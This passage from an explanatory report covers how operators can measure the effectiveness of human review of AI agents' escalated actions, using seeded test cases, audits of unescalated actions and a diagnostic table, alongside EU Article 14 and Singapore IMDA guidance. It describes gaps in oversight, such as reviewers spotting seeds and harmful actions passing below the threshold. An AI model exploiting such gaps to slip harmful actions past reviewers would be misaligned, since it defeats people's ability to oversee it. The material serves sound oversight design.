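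Some changes, such as a new model, are hard to switch on and off each day. The operator can instead introduce them to one team at a time, in random order. If misses rise in each team just after its own change, the change is probably responsible. If they rise in every team in the same week, the cause is more likely to be something the teams share, such as a new kind of attack. With only three or four teams, one unusual week can still mislead the operator. Singapore's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (IMDA, 2026) recommends that organisations define in advance which changes trigger a review, because a change to one agent can affect others connected to it. Those reviews are also a good time to run extra audits.

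The operator can narrow down the cause before running any experiment by reading the three kinds of record together. In the table, "steady" means that audits find harmful actions no more often than before.

| Rejected escalations | Seeded test cases | Audits of unescalated actions | Likely cause | What to check next |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fewer | Steady | Steady or better | The agent proposes fewer harmful actions | Whether the model or its tasks changed |
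| Fewer | Worse | Steady | Weaker review | Workload, and whether d′ or c has moved |
| Fewer or steady | Steady | Worse | The score or the tasks have drifted | Calibration on fresh audits |
| More | Steady | Steady | The agent proposes more harmful actions, or reviewers reject more harmless ones | How many rejections an expert confirms |
| Steady | Better | Steady, but complaints rise | Reviewers recognise the seeds, or auditors miss harm | New seeds and a second auditor |

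Reviewers who have learned to spot seeds could also produce the same pattern as a better agent. They would reject seeds as often as before but approve real escalations without reading them, and the audits would stay clean because the threshold still worked. An operator who sees fewer rejections should therefore audit some approved escalations before concluding that the agent has improved. The table will also fit poorly when several causes operate at once.

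### What regulators ask for

The EU's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk systems, but its article on oversight doesn't require anyone to measure how well that oversight works. The European Commission's *Article 14* (text as amended to 27 July 2026) requires that people be able to oversee such a system effectively while it is in use. The provider must supply the system in a way that enables overseers to understand its limits, interpret its output, override it and stop it. They must also be able to "remain aware" of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a system's output.

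Article 14 does not specify a hit rate for reviewers, a test, or an audit schedule. A provider might try to meet the requirement on automation bias with training or an on-screen warning, but neither would show whether reviewers still catch errors. A regulator could still argue that nobody can know whether oversight is effective without testing it. Mitchell and colleagues make a related criticism of governance frameworks in general, which list what overseers must be able to do but include little about whether they realistically can.

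The article's most specific rule covers systems that identify people remotely from biometric data, such as their faces. At least two competent people must separately confirm an identification before anyone acts on it, with exceptions for some law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum uses. If each person independently caught 75% of wrong identifications, together they would catch 94%. They would catch fewer if they found the same faces confusing, and the rule doesn't require anyone to check how often that happens.

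These requirements don't apply yet. In July 2026 the EU postponed the part of the Act that contains Article 14, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. For stand-alone high-risk systems, which include certain uses in employment, education, critical infrastructure and law enforcement, the start date moved from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence*, from the Slovenian regulator AKOS, confirms the new date. For AI inside products already covered by EU safety law, the start date is 2 August 2028, according to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026). An ordinary coding or refund agent may not count as high-risk.

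Singapore's IMDA recommends that organisations regularly audit whether human oversight is still effective by looking at how often reviewers reject or modify the agent's actions, how long they take, and whether any reviewer's decisions differ sharply from everyone else's. It warns that a low rejection rate may mean reviewers are approving without thinking. The framework is advice on good practice and sets no required level for any of these figures.

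All three indicators come from the reviewers' own decisions, so they share the weakness of the escalation log. An organisation that mistook a good reviewer's high approval rate for rubber-stamping might push the reviewer to reject harmless work. If all the reviewers became careless at the same time, none would stand out. The guidance on oversight recommends automated monitoring alongside human review, such as alerts for attempted unauthorised access and searches for unusual sequences of actions. These can catch some harm that the threshold misses, but they don't estimate how much remains. The guidance doesn't recommend seeded test cases or random audits of unescalated actions.

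In *Human oversight in AI should be measured, not assumed*, an opinion letter in The Business Times, Wei You Pan of the database company MongoDB argues that banks need to know where human intervention catches serious problems and where it only adds delay. He cites a McKinsey finding that human oversight made up 70% to 75% of the variable running costs of one banking customer-service agent. He also accepts that a checkpoint may be worth keeping for accountability even if reviewers rarely intervene. Rare intervention is therefore a poor reason to remove a checkpoint, particularly one that guards against rare, severe harm.

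### No long-running evaluation yet

Nobody appears to have published a long-running evaluation of a deployed agent's escalation threshold that both tests the same reviewers repeatedly and randomly audits unescalated actions. Anthropic's experiment tested each person only once, and the company's approval rates for Claude Code users don't measure how many harmful actions users approved or never saw. The airport study of projected threats followed screeners for four years, but screeners look at every bag, so the study had no equivalent of an unescalated action.
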